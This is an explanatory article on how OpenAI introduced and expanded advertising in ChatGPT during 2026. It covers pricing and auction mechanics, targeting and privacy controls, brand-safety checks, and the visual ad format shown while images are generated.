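# Ads shown while ChatGPT generates images

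## How ChatGPT came to carry ads

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that responds to typed requests with text or images. It carried no advertising for its first three years. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some users in the United States, and by the end of August it was selling them in more than 40 countries. Those ads appeared below finished replies. On 5 October OpenAI announced ads that appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to make an image. By then the company had spent eight months working out who sees ads, what they contain and how advertisers pay for them.

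### The announcement of January 2026

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI later adopted advertising, and NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) quoted his remark to highlight the change.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States within weeks. The announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) by the executive Fidji Simo, also brought ChatGPT Go to American users. Go is an $8-a-month subscription that OpenAI had been rolling out abroad since August 2025. The two were connected because OpenAI argued that ads would pay for looser usage limits on the free and low-cost plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called the decision a major shift and tied it to the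 company's wish for more varied revenue before a possible stock market listing.

Simo's post also set out five principles for advertising, which OpenAI has repeated with nearly every expansion since. Under "answer independence", ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always labeled and kept separate from the answer. OpenAI has since added in a help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT cannot, by default, see the ad on the user's screen. To ask ChatGPT about an ad, the user must first share it through a menu.

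OpenAI promises "conversation privacy", meaning that it will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. OpenAI still uses the conversation to choose the ad. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and see a user's words only if the user chooses to message them through an ad.

Under its promise of "choice and control", OpenAI lets users dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete the data used for ads, and switch off ads personalization, the setting that lets ads draw on past chats and other activity. Users who switch it off still see ads, which OpenAI chooses based on the current conversation and basic facts such as language and general location. The company also promises always to offer a way to avoid ads.

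The other two principles concern motives. "Mission alignment" means that advertising exists to widen access to AI, and "long-term value" means that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. All five principles are OpenAI's own promises, and outsiders can check some more easily than others. For example, users can see whether an ad has a label, but they can't tell from the screen whether an answer would have read differently without the advertiser.

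### Who sees ads, and what they see

The test that began on 9 February covered logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education as the plans without ads. That division still holds, though the user help page now implies that some people see ads without logging in. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors or in conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

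Users on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off ads without paying if they accept fewer daily messages. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported at the launch that Go users could do the same, but OpenAI says the option is only for the Free plan. A Go subscriber who doesn't want ads therefore has to switch to Free and take the option there, or upgrade to Plus or Pro. Free users who turn off ads may also lose tools such as image generation, according to OpenAI. Where OpenAI applies that restriction, anyone who wants to make images in ChatGPT without ads has to buy Plus or a more expensive plan.

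The standard ad, the only format at the launch, is a small card below ChatGPT's reply. In a guide for advertisers, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the company lists its parts:

- the advertiser's name and its favicon, a miniature logo
- a title and a short description
- an image
- a link to a page of the advertiser's choosing

OpenAI's mock-up from February shows a user asking ChatGPT for help with a potluck dinner. ChatGPT gives planning tips, followed by a sponsored card from a grocer for an enchilada kit, with the price and cooking time. The subject of the conversation is already clear by the time the user reaches the card. A note says that ads do not influence the answers and that chats stay private.

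### Paying by the view and by the click

For the first three months, advertisers could buy these ads only by the impression, which is one showing of an ad to one user. The price of a thousand impressions is called the CPM (cost per mille). The usual alternative in online advertising is CPC (cost per click), where the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks.

The click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click, converts one price into the other. Take a CPM of $20 and a click-through rate of 0.5%, both of them round numbers for illustration. A thousand impressions bring 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 clicks. The advertiser has paid $20 for them, so each click cost $4. In general:

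cost per click = CPM ÷ (1,000 × click-through rate)

If the click-through rate falls by half, to 0.25%, an advertiser who pays by the impression gets an average of 2.5 clicks per thousand impressions, at $8 each. An advertiser who had agreed to pay $4 a click still pays $4, but OpenAI gets $10 from the thousand impressions instead of $20. CPC therefore shifts the risk that people ignore the ad to OpenAI from the advertiser, who bears it under CPM.

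Advertisers had to commit at least $50,000 to join the early pilot, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*. OpenAI worked directly with a small group of them. In a 26 March update to its post on the test, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It gave no figures for either finding, so its claims are hard to assess. Based on these results, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

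Both restrictions ended on 5 May, when OpenAI dropped the $50,000 minimum and introduced CPC bidding and a test version of Ads Manager (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Ads Manager is a self-service website where businesses can register, upload ads, set a budget and a bid, and follow the results. Larger advertisers could also buy through agency groups such as WPP and Publicis or advertising technology firms such as Criteo, but OpenAI's own system still controlled where each ad appeared.

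OpenAI had also just released tools for tracking what people do after they click an ad. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports a purchase or sign-up. The other, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser's own systems send these reports.

OpenAI now recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click for CPC campaigns. This is a maximum, since an auction sets the actual price. Advertisers who pay by the impression all had the same fixed maximum bid until about the start of June, but since then they have been able to set their own.

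### New formats, May to September

The look of the ads changed more slowly than the ways of buying them. In May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* described a single format, small and mostly text, and said this was deliberate. OpenAI's advertising executives repeatedly told marketers that ads must not worsen the user's experience.

Later that month the company started to make the design less restrictive. Digiday, a trade publication for marketers, saw mock-ups of a version of the standard ad with a larger image and an optional button. OpenAI told advertisers by email that it was trying buttons such as "shop now" and "book now" on a small subset of ads. The mock-ups also included an upright shopping format with prices and customer reviews, which would let three or four ads appear side by side.

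Advertisers received another email at the start of June. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing ads from several advertisers in one placement, again on a small subset. A single reply could then carry competing offers instead of one.

OpenAI introduced product carousels in August. A carousel is a row of items from one retailer that a user can look through, and it replaces the standard ad at the bottom of the conversation. Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026) explained that OpenAI draws the items from the retailer's product catalogue and that its system, not the advertiser, chooses between a carousel and a single product. The article also said that OpenAI had largely relied on one format for the previous five months. So the tests of May and June had apparently not gone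 far, and a typical ChatGPT ad in the summer of 2026 still looked much as it had in February.

Ads spread to new countries faster. By 11 August, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea had joined the United States and the three countries added in the spring, for a total of nine. A week later, OpenAI announced an expansion to 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The initial offer in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not include personalized ads, so ads there were chosen using less information than in the United States.

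OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, put the total at over 40 countries and the number of advertisers in the tens of thousands. By then, most campaigns (by number, not size) used either CPC or outcome-optimized bidding, in which OpenAI's system looks for the users most likely to buy or sign up. In the spring pilot, every advertiser had paid for views.

The last new format before October was the least like the card under the reply. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser and ask about the product. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reported the test the same day. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, added that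 only some American advertisers were taking part. The chats are clearly labelled as advertising, and OpenAI says it keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's original conversation. The idea had been part of the plan from the start. In the January post, Simo imagined users asking an ad questions before deciding whether to buy.

### The wait for an image

All of these formats, including Sponsored Agents, begin with an ad that accompanies a reply. Image generation creates a different opportunity for ads because users have to wait. They can start reading a text reply while it is still being generated, but a picture is of little use until it is nearly complete, and the model has to plan it before rendering it. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Image generation*, that complex prompts may take up to two minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives a time of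 as little as six seconds for its faster model at the lowest quality setting. Both figures are for the API, the service that lets other companies' software use the models, so they are only a rough guide to the wait inside ChatGPT.

The wait during which ChatGPT can show an ad is also getting shorter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from 8 September, reported a cut of up to 50% in generation time compared with Images 2.0. Images 2.6, released on 4 November, is 50% faster again. Together, the two updates could cut a one-minute wait to as little as 15 seconds if "50% faster" means half the time, or 20 seconds if it means one and a half times the speed.

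OpenAI put the number of images generated at more than 3 billion a week in September and 4 billion in November. Those totals include images that developers make through the API and images made by subscribers whose plans carry no ads, so the number of waits for an image that could carry an ad is smaller, though the totals aren't enough to work out by how much.

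## The visual ad format, from announcement to first sightings

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), a post dated 5 October, announced an ad designed for the wait while ChatGPT generates an image. The company called it a "new visual ad format". Most of the rest of the post was about how advertisers could measure their results or control what their ads appear next to. OpenAI then opened a similar product, the multi-image ad, to all advertisers. Its instructions for that ad do not mention image generation. Five weeks after the post, two people shared screenshots of the visual ad format in use.

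### What OpenAI announced

The new format relies mainly on images, whereas the standard ad is mostly text with one small image. OpenAI suggested that the images could give people ideas for using a product, show it in use, or show an experience it makes possible. For example, a furniture shop could use a picture of a finished living room instead of a sofa and a sentence about it. OpenAI wanted the images to introduce people to new brands as well as help them decide what to buy. An advertiser trying to introduce a brand may be satisfied if people notice and remember the ad, even if few click.

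Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing Visual ChatGPT Ad Format*, quoted OpenAI's plan to begin the test in the United States later in October with "an initial group of advertisers". OpenAI wrote that it would "initially" test the format during image generation, so it may intend to use the format elsewhere in ChatGPT later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of the announcement, also mentioned plans for further formats.

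OpenAI's description of the test does not give the number of advertisers or the share of users included. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, but that figure does not show the size of the test because it is worldwide and includes subscribers who get no ads and people who never ask for an image.

The company also promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the image being created. "Separate" could mean that the ad has its own space on the screen, or that advertisers can't pay to have their products appear in the image. OpenAI repeated its promise that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, which suggests that it meant both, but it did not say whether "answers" includes images. Anyone can check the ad's placement with a screenshot. To check whether ads affect the images themselves, researchers would have to compare many images made from the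 same prompts with and without ads.

OpenAI illustrated the post with a mock-up of two phone screens. Both show ads from a business named Heirloom Grocery, with product images and "Learn more" buttons, while ChatGPT is making a picture. Schwartz pointed out that the picture is 62% done and the ad below it has already loaded. The user can therefore look at the ad while watching the picture's progress.

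### The multi-image ad

On 26 October, OpenAI released the multi-image ad as an open beta, a test version that any advertiser can use. According to OpenAI's help page *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, the advertiser chooses "Multiple images" instead of "Single image" in Ads Manager and uploads four to six square pictures. The title and description follow the same rules as in a single-image ad. Advertisers can use either kind in campaigns that aim for reach (showing the ad to many people), clicks, or conversions such as purchases and sign-ups.

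Users can click on any of the images, but they all lead to the same web page. When the beta opened, the only button available was "Learn more".

Advertisers often add tags to a link so that their own software can record which ad a visitor came from. Because every image in a multi-image ad has the same link, advertisers can't use the tags to see which image the visitor clicked. A furniture shop that wants to know whether the living room picture attracts more buyers than the sofa picture would have to put them in separate ads and compare the results.

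A multi-image ad differs from the product carousel that OpenAI introduced in August, though both can show a row of pictures. OpenAI fills the carousel from a retailer's catalog, while the advertiser picks the pictures in a multi-image ad, which could all show one product. If they show different products, clicking on a picture of a lamp may take the user to a page for the whole range. OpenAI advises advertisers to link to a relevant product page, collection or article instead of a general homepage.

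The advice on pictures is more cautious than the October announcement. OpenAI asks for simple images that match the text and warns against abstract or cluttered ones. A picture of an experience could meet those requirements, but the advertiser would have to make its connection to the product obvious.

### Is it the ad shown during image generation?

An ad's format is what it consists of, and its placement is where it appears. In Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, complained that OpenAI had gone ahead with a global launch after testing only one format and one placement. The October announcement introduced a new format and a new placement together. The help page for the multi-image ad describes its format but not its placement.

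The multi-image ad is probably the visual format that OpenAI announced. OpenAI promised a test in late October, and the multi-image ad arrived on the 26th. Both designs use images to do what the standard ad does with text, and the "Learn more" buttons in the mock-up match the only button that multi-image ads had at first. Schwartz (2026) evidently thought they were the same too. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*, he reported an email from OpenAI about the open beta and linked the words "Multi-image ads" to his earlier article on the visual format.

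That link is Schwartz's interpretation, and the terms of the two releases don't quite match. OpenAI planned to test the visual format with an initial group of advertisers in the United States. It opened the multi-image ad to every advertiser, and the help page lists no country restrictions. OpenAI may have released the format widely but limited the new placement to a small test, or these may be two separate products that look alike. The matching "Learn more" buttons are weak evidence by themselves because the label is so common in online advertising.

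The multi-image ad is probably the visual format under another name, with image generation as one of the places it can appear. But an advertiser who buys one can't assume from the help page that OpenAI will show it to people waiting for an image. OpenAI might also show single-image ads during the wait, not only ads with four to six pictures.

### The sightings of 10 November

Juozas Kaziukėnas, who had spotted several new ChatGPT advertising features before their release, posted on X on 10 November that ChatGPT was showing ads while it generated images. He had started seeing them that day. His screenshot showed a pet food ad, although his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food". Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, reported the post the same morning. By then Schwartz had managed to get one of these ads himself, and he published his own screenshot and video of it.

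The ads came with the line "Here's an ad while we create your image." Schwartz added that the ad disappears once the image is ready.

These reports and OpenAI's mock-up show most of what a user sees, although details of the live layout may differ from the mock-up.

Suppose someone whose account gets ads asks ChatGPT for a picture for a birthday card. ChatGPT starts making it and shows its progress. Below the unfinished picture, the user sees the line about an ad, followed by the ad itself. The user can click on the ad to visit the advertiser's page or ignore it and wait. Nothing in the announcement or in Schwartz's report suggests that the user has to do anything with the ad before getting the picture. When ChatGPT finishes, the ad disappears and the picture stays.

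The time a user has to look at the ad therefore depends on the speed of the image model:

time with the ad on screen = time to make the image − delay before the ad appears

Suppose the ad appears after 4 seconds. It would be on screen for 20 seconds if the image takes 24 seconds to generate, but only 8 seconds if a faster model takes 12. Halving the wait would cut the ad's time on screen by 60%, because the initial delay stays the same. So the faster models that OpenAI released in September and November probably made this placement less valuable per image, unless the ads also load faster or people make more images.

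Anyone who wants to read the ad's small print, take a screenshot or visit the advertiser also has to do so before the picture is ready, when the ad disappears. A standard ad sits below a finished reply, where people can read it at their own pace.

### How much the screenshots can establish

The screenshots and the video are good evidence that the format was live on 10 November and that OpenAI was labeling it. The line above the ad contains the word "ad" rather than a vaguer term such as "promoted". The screenshots and video are much weaker evidence of when the test started. Schwartz wrote that the format "seems to be live" and cited no confirmation from OpenAI. The November launch date comes from his report and Kaziukėnas's post.

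OpenAI had planned to start in October, but it may have missed that date or begun on time with a test so small that neither man saw it. The lack of earlier screenshots doesn't settle the matter, because the ads disappear once the image is finished, and a user who thought nothing of one in October couldn't have gone back to capture it. Kaziukėnas said he started seeing the ads "today", but that only dates their arrival on his own account. It is safest to say that the test was running by 10 November.

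Schwartz's success in getting an ad is weak evidence that the test was not tiny. A randomly chosen eligible user would have been 50 times as likely to be included if OpenAI had been showing the ads to half of eligible users rather than 1%. But Schwartz was not a random user. He covers ChatGPT's ads for a living, went looking for this one after Kaziukėnas alerted him, and did not report how many attempts or accounts it took. He would also have had less reason to write about the ads if he had failed to get one.

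How often the ads appear is just as uncertain. A screenshot shows only one request, so it can't support Schwartz's implication that anyone who asks for an image will get an ad. Counting posts on X would exaggerate the frequency, because people are more likely to post a surprising new ad than an ordinary wait without one. The video can show how long one ad stayed on the screen, but not how long ads usually stay, since waits vary with the model and the prompt. OpenAI could answer these questions from its own records. Outsiders would need a group of users who recorded every image request, including those that came without an ad.

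The pet-food ad is also a single case. It shows that OpenAI does not always match these ads to the subject of the conversation, but one ad can't show how often mismatches occur. Ads personalization or a shortage of advertisers in an early test could explain this one.

### Changes since the first sightings

OpenAI has continued to change the look of its ads, but none of the reported changes is specific to image generation. The email that Schwartz covered on 30 October also announced a wider desktop version of the standard ad. The company tested buttons such as "shop now" in May and announced new call-to-action buttons for single-image ads in late November.

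By early December, similar buttons seemed to have reached multi-image ads. *OpenAI Testing More Visual ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) shows two examples found by Brodie Clark, who posts about such changes under the name SERPalerts. Clark described a "new highly visual ad format" that looked like a product carousel but led to the advertiser's homepage in his example. That fits the multi-image ad, which has a single link, although OpenAI advises against destinations like a homepage.

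It is less clear how new the buttons were. Multi-image ads had offered "Learn more" since October, so the change may have been a wider choice of wording or a more prominent design. Schwartz did not report whether Clark's ads appeared during image generation. If they appeared below ordinary replies, that would suggest that multi-image ads are not shown only while users wait for an image.

A day later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enable Agent Chats* that advertisers could add a chat button with wording such as "Chat with us" or "Start chat". The button extends the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI announced in September. Schwartz described it as an addition to ChatGPT ads in general, so it may not be available on the ads shown during image generation. If OpenAI offers it there, users will have only until their picture is ready and the ad disappears to decide whether to chat with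 the advertiser.

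## How an ad is chosen, priced and kept out of a conversation

In its help pages and policies, OpenAI explains how it selects ChatGPT ads in general, with only a few lines about the visual format. Its help page for users now calls that format "a multi-image visual ad format" and describes several images from one advertiser appearing while ChatGPT makes a picture, so these ads very likely come from the multi-image beta in Ads Manager. OpenAI lists no separate selection rules for them, so the general ones probably apply.

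In outline, OpenAI checks that the user can be shown ads and that the conversation is suitable for them, looks for ads that might fit, and holds an auction among them. Its system may do these steps in a different order.

### Who can see an ad

OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, even on the Free and Go plans. It judges age from account information and, where available, a model that predicts age. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, and the general topics they discuss. A teenager who enters a false birth date may therefore still see no ads.

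On that page, OpenAI gives no error rate for the model. An adult misclassified as a teenager only misses some ads, but a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult will see them. The age check also requires an account. OpenAI limits ads for logged-out users to ones suitable for all ages, so a child using ChatGPT without an account may see ads, though not for mature products.

Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads. OpenAI does not say on the page whether users can make images in them. If users can, Temporary Chats would be a free way to avoid the visual ad format.

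### Which conversations are off limits

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, bar ads from some conversations because advertisers would not want to appear near them. These include conversations about graphic violence, sexual content, hate, serious crime, political campaigning, gambling, weapons and disasters. The policies also bar ads when the user seems vulnerable, for example because of grief, loneliness, a serious illness, money trouble or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

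When deciding whether to show an ad, OpenAI considers the subject, whether it is central to the conversation, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Ads can still appear if a restricted subject is only mentioned in passing, and they can be withheld even if the user's purpose is fictional or educational. Under these rules, ads should not appear with a request for an image of a candidate's campaign poster. They should probably not appear with a gory battle scene either, even if the battle is between elves and orcs. A portrait of a knight who happens to carry a sword would probably be acceptable.

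Image requests can be short, which could make vulnerable users harder to detect. Someone who asks ChatGPT to turn a photo of their father into an oil painting may want a birthday present or a picture for his funeral. Unless the user mentions the funeral, perhaps earlier in the conversation, OpenAI's safeguards have little evidence that the user is grieving.

In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the exclusion for sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the rules no longer keep ads away from medical advice in the way OpenAI described at launch. Under the current wording, an ad could appear with a general question about how much sleep adults need, but should not appear with a user's account of their own serious illness. OpenAI acknowledges in its policies that a prohibited ad may sometimes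 get through, but it has published no figures on how often its system misclassifies a conversation.

OpenAI reviews the ads as well as the conversations. Automated systems, including language models, check the advertiser, the ad's text and images, and the page it links to, and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI rejects ads for alcohol, gambling, dating and political causes, among others, and accepts ads for financial and health services only from approved advertisers. Since September it has also reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its competitive position.

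### Finding ads that might fit

If a conversation passes these checks, OpenAI's system compares its topic with each ad's title, text and landing page. It also uses "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their product may be relevant. A dog-food company might write "choosing food for a new puppy". OpenAI says the hints guide the matching but do not work as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation.

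Advertisers can also target people by location, by platform and through custom audiences, which are groups built from an advertiser's own customer records. Digital Applied (2026) dated the terms for uploading those records to about 17 June. An advertiser can include a custom audience in a campaign or exclude it, for instance to avoid paying for ads to existing customers. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag* concluded that advertisers have gained more control over who does not see a campaign than over which conversations trigger it.

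According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI's system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so the system can match "What should I feed my eight-week-old labrador?" with an ad for puppy food even if they have few words in common. To save time, it uses an index that finds close matches without comparing the conversation with every ad. A language model trained for the task also interprets the conversation and selects candidate ads.

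*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over the course of a conversation. The same system runs the auction and delivers the ad. Using earlier messages could matter for image requests, where the final prompt may be only a few words long.

Advertisers do not see the queries that OpenAI's system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to report results prompt by prompt, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). The dog-food company can see that people clicked on its ad, but not what they were discussing. In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI interviewee told aiadeconomy that this privacy is a reason for OpenAI to do the matching itself. An advertiser can't judge which ad suits a conversation without access to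 it.

Because ad selection runs separately from the chat model, a slow or failed ad search does not delay an answer. If the visual ad format works the same way, a slow search would shorten the ad's time on screen without delaying the picture.

### The auction and the charge

OpenAI uses what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" to choose among eligible ads. It has not published the formula. In the textbook version, the auctioneer multiplies each advertiser's maximum bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose two advertisers are bidding for a click:

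| Advertiser | Maximum bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

B wins with the lower bid because its ad is more relevant. It then pays only as much as it needs to match A's score:

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance = 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50

B's maximum bid helps determine whether it wins, but A's score determines the price, so B would pay $2.50 even if it had bid $10. Advertisers therefore have less reason to bid below what a click is worth to them than if the winner paid its own bid.

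To beat B, A would have to bid more than $4.80, because 4.80 × 0.5 equals B's score of 2.4. A could also win by improving its ad. If the ad's relevance rose to 0.7, A's $4 bid would score 2.8, and A would pay 2.4 ÷ 0.7, or about $3.43. The Keyword described a simpler rule in which the highest bidder wins and pays just above the next bid. Under that rule, A would have won for slightly more than $3, regardless of how well its ad fitted the conversation.

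Because advertisers pay per click, OpenAI has a financial reason to consider relevance. Suppose the relevance scores represent click-through rates of 0.5% for A and 0.8% for B. In a thousand impressions, A would get five clicks and B would get eight. At their maximum bids of $4 and $3 a click, those would earn OpenAI at most $20 from A and $24 from B. At the auction price of $2.50, B's eight clicks bring in $20, as much as OpenAI could have earned from A. OpenAI's actual measure of relevance may include more than the chance of a click, since the company says it aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users.

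Advertisers pay for impressions in a Reach campaign and for valid clicks in a Clicks campaign. If they choose outcome-optimized bidding with click billing, they still pay for clicks, not sales. For example, if 40 people click at $2.50 each, the advertiser pays $100 whether or not anyone buys.

An advertiser who buys impressions would presumably pay for an ad shown during image generation even if the user looked away until the image was ready. OpenAI does not say in its pricing guide how long an ad must stay on screen to count as an impression, which matters more for this placement than for a card that remains below a reply.

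### How an unrelated ad could win

The Keyword reported in June that ads appear only when the topic of the current chat matches an available advertiser. But the pet-food ad that Juozas Kaziukėnas saw in November appeared in a conversation unrelated to pets. The way the auction works could explain this in more than one way, but none of these explanations is confirmed.

There may have been few advertisers competing. OpenAI had planned to start the test with an initial group of advertisers, and if the pet-food company was the only eligible bidder, its ad could have been shown even with a very low relevance score. OpenAI could prevent this by setting a minimum relevance score, but it has not published one.

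Several advertisers may also have bid, all with ads that fitted badly. Suppose the pet-food company bid $5 with a relevance of 0.1, for a score of 0.5, and a furniture shop bid $3 with a relevance of 0.15, for a score of 0.45. The pet-food ad would win although the furniture ad was a slightly better match. The pet-food company would pay 0.45 ÷ 0.1 = $4.50 for a click, a high price because its ad was a poor match.

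The ad may instead have been more relevant to Kaziukėnas himself than to his conversation. If he had ads personalization on, OpenAI could have used an earlier chat about a dog to choose the ad. He might also have been in a custom audience, for example because he had once bought something from the advertiser. He doesn't say in his post whether he has a pet or which settings he uses.

Users can look into such cases through the "About this ad" option on the ad itself, or in the settings, which contain a history of ads and a list of the topics used to choose them. If the history includes ads shown during image generation, a user could check the advertiser's name after the ad has disappeared. A better test would be for many people to repeat the same image requests with personalization on and off. If a shortage of advertisers were the cause, the same few companies should keep appearing under both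 settings.

Unrelated ads may be more common with image requests because many of these requests contain little information about what the user might buy. OpenAI argues that its ads can be relevant because people explain what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what limits they face. Someone asking which food suits an elderly dog with a sensitive stomach provides those details, while someone asking for a watercolor of a fox in the snow probably doesn't.

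Some image requests do suggest a purchase. A user who asks to see their living room with a green velvet sofa may well want to buy one, and a request for a child's party invitation suggests a need for cakes and balloons. Earlier messages may also give the system more information. OpenAI does not say in its help pages whether it uses uploaded photos or the picture ChatGPT is making to choose ads. It also has not published relevance scores by type of request, so the idea that image prompts show weaker buying intent is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, these ads may suit companies seeking brand awareness better than those seeking immediate sales.

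### What OpenAI uses and what advertisers receive

Besides past chats, ads personalization lets OpenAI use ChatGPT's memories of a person and the ads they have hidden or clicked. Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory while leaving personalization on. Even with personalization off, OpenAI can consider a user's device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, which covered OpenAI's August notice to users.

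Users can dismiss or report an ad. If they delete their ad data, OpenAI stops using it but may keep it on its servers for up to 30 days. Hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. However, a conversation about an ad can affect later chats if the user shares the ad with ChatGPT and lets it refer to past conversations.

Advertisers receive totals that include views, clicks, conversions and spending. OpenAI says it does not give them users' names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. But when someone clicks on an ad, the advertiser's website can collect information about them, as it can about any other visitor.

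An advertiser may also learn something about the conversation from a click. Suppose a jeweler runs an ad for engagement rings with the hint "planning a proposal" and adds a tag to the link. The jeweler can guess that a visitor who arrives through that link was asking ChatGPT about proposals, but can't be sure, because hints don't strictly control where ads appear. The pet-food case suggests how wrong such a guess could be.

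Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reported that the policy lets them share information about purchases, which can help show whether an ad led to a sale. They can also send customer lists for custom audiences. A user's relationship with a shop can therefore affect the ads they see in ChatGPT even if they have never mentioned the shop there.

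OpenAI separately shares some user data to advertise its own products elsewhere. According to its help page on marketing privacy, it gives marketing partners identifiers and some basic commercial and browsing information, such as whether someone has signed up for the free tier. OpenAI acknowledges that some US state privacy laws treat this as targeted advertising. The opt-out is under "Marketing Privacy" in the data controls, away from the ad controls, so people who want to limit both uses of their data need to look in both places.

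### Negative Phrases and outside checks

OpenAI's list of unsuitable conversations can't cover every company's concerns. An airline may want to avoid conversations about plane crashes, for example, while a publisher of aviation history may welcome them. Advertisers call this kind of preference brand suitability, as distinct from brand safety, which usually means avoiding content that hardly any advertiser would accept.

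Some advertisers can set their own limits on where their ads appear by listing Negative Phrases. If a user's message contains one of these phrases, the advertiser's ad does not appear. Ashley Fletcher of Adthena, which sells software to search advertisers, spotted the feature in a British account in August. *ChatGPT Ads quietly adds negative phrases* (Fletcher, 2026) reports a limit of 100 phrases of up to 100 characters each. OpenAI offers the feature only to "qualifying advertisers" with narrow requirements, and does not explain on its help page how to qualify.

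This is a stricter control than a context hint, but it depends on wording. If the airline blocks "plane crash", its ad should not appear with a request for a picture of a plane crash. A request for "a burning jet at the end of a runway" would not match the phrase, though OpenAI's general safeguards might still catch it. Blocking "crash" alone would cover more requests about accidents but could also exclude someone making a cover for a crash course in Spanish. The feature checks the user's message, so it doesn't block ads over something unpleasant that appears only in the finished picture.

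Advertisers also want someone other than OpenAI to check where ads appear. In October, OpenAI announced that it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that sell such checks. IAS described its work as further along. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) reported the same day that a select group of advertisers was already receiving reports. IAS said the reports would help advertisers compare ad placements with its content categories, evaluate ChatGPT as a place to advertise, and track quality over time.

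Rijo noted that IAS had not disclosed the pilot's size, start date or method. The method matters because OpenAI has promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. IAS could receive limited data about placements from OpenAI, run its own code where the ads appear, or create sample conversations and see which ones get ads. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* quotes a statement in which the IAS chief executive, Lidiane Jones, promised to assess the safeguards across "a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while protecting real users' privacy. That sounds like testing with sample conversations, at least for part of the work.

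IAS can use sample conversations to measure how often the safeguards fail in tests, but not to tell an advertiser exactly where its own ads ran. If IAS wrote 1,000 unsuitable conversations and ads appeared in 20 of them, the failure rate would be 2%. If 1% of real conversations were unsuitable and the safeguards failed at the same rate, unsuitable conversations with ads could make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of all conversations, or 2 in every 10,000. The estimate would be wrong if real users phrased things in ways the testers had not thought of.

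DoubleVerify's pilot was still in development on 7 October. That day, Rijo (2026) asked in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* whether the company would disclose its methods along with its early results. The statements from DoubleVerify and IAS in OpenAI's announcement do not mention image generation. To check the visual format properly, the two companies would need to examine image prompts and, ideally, the pictures that appear next to the ads.

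### Labels and the EU ad library

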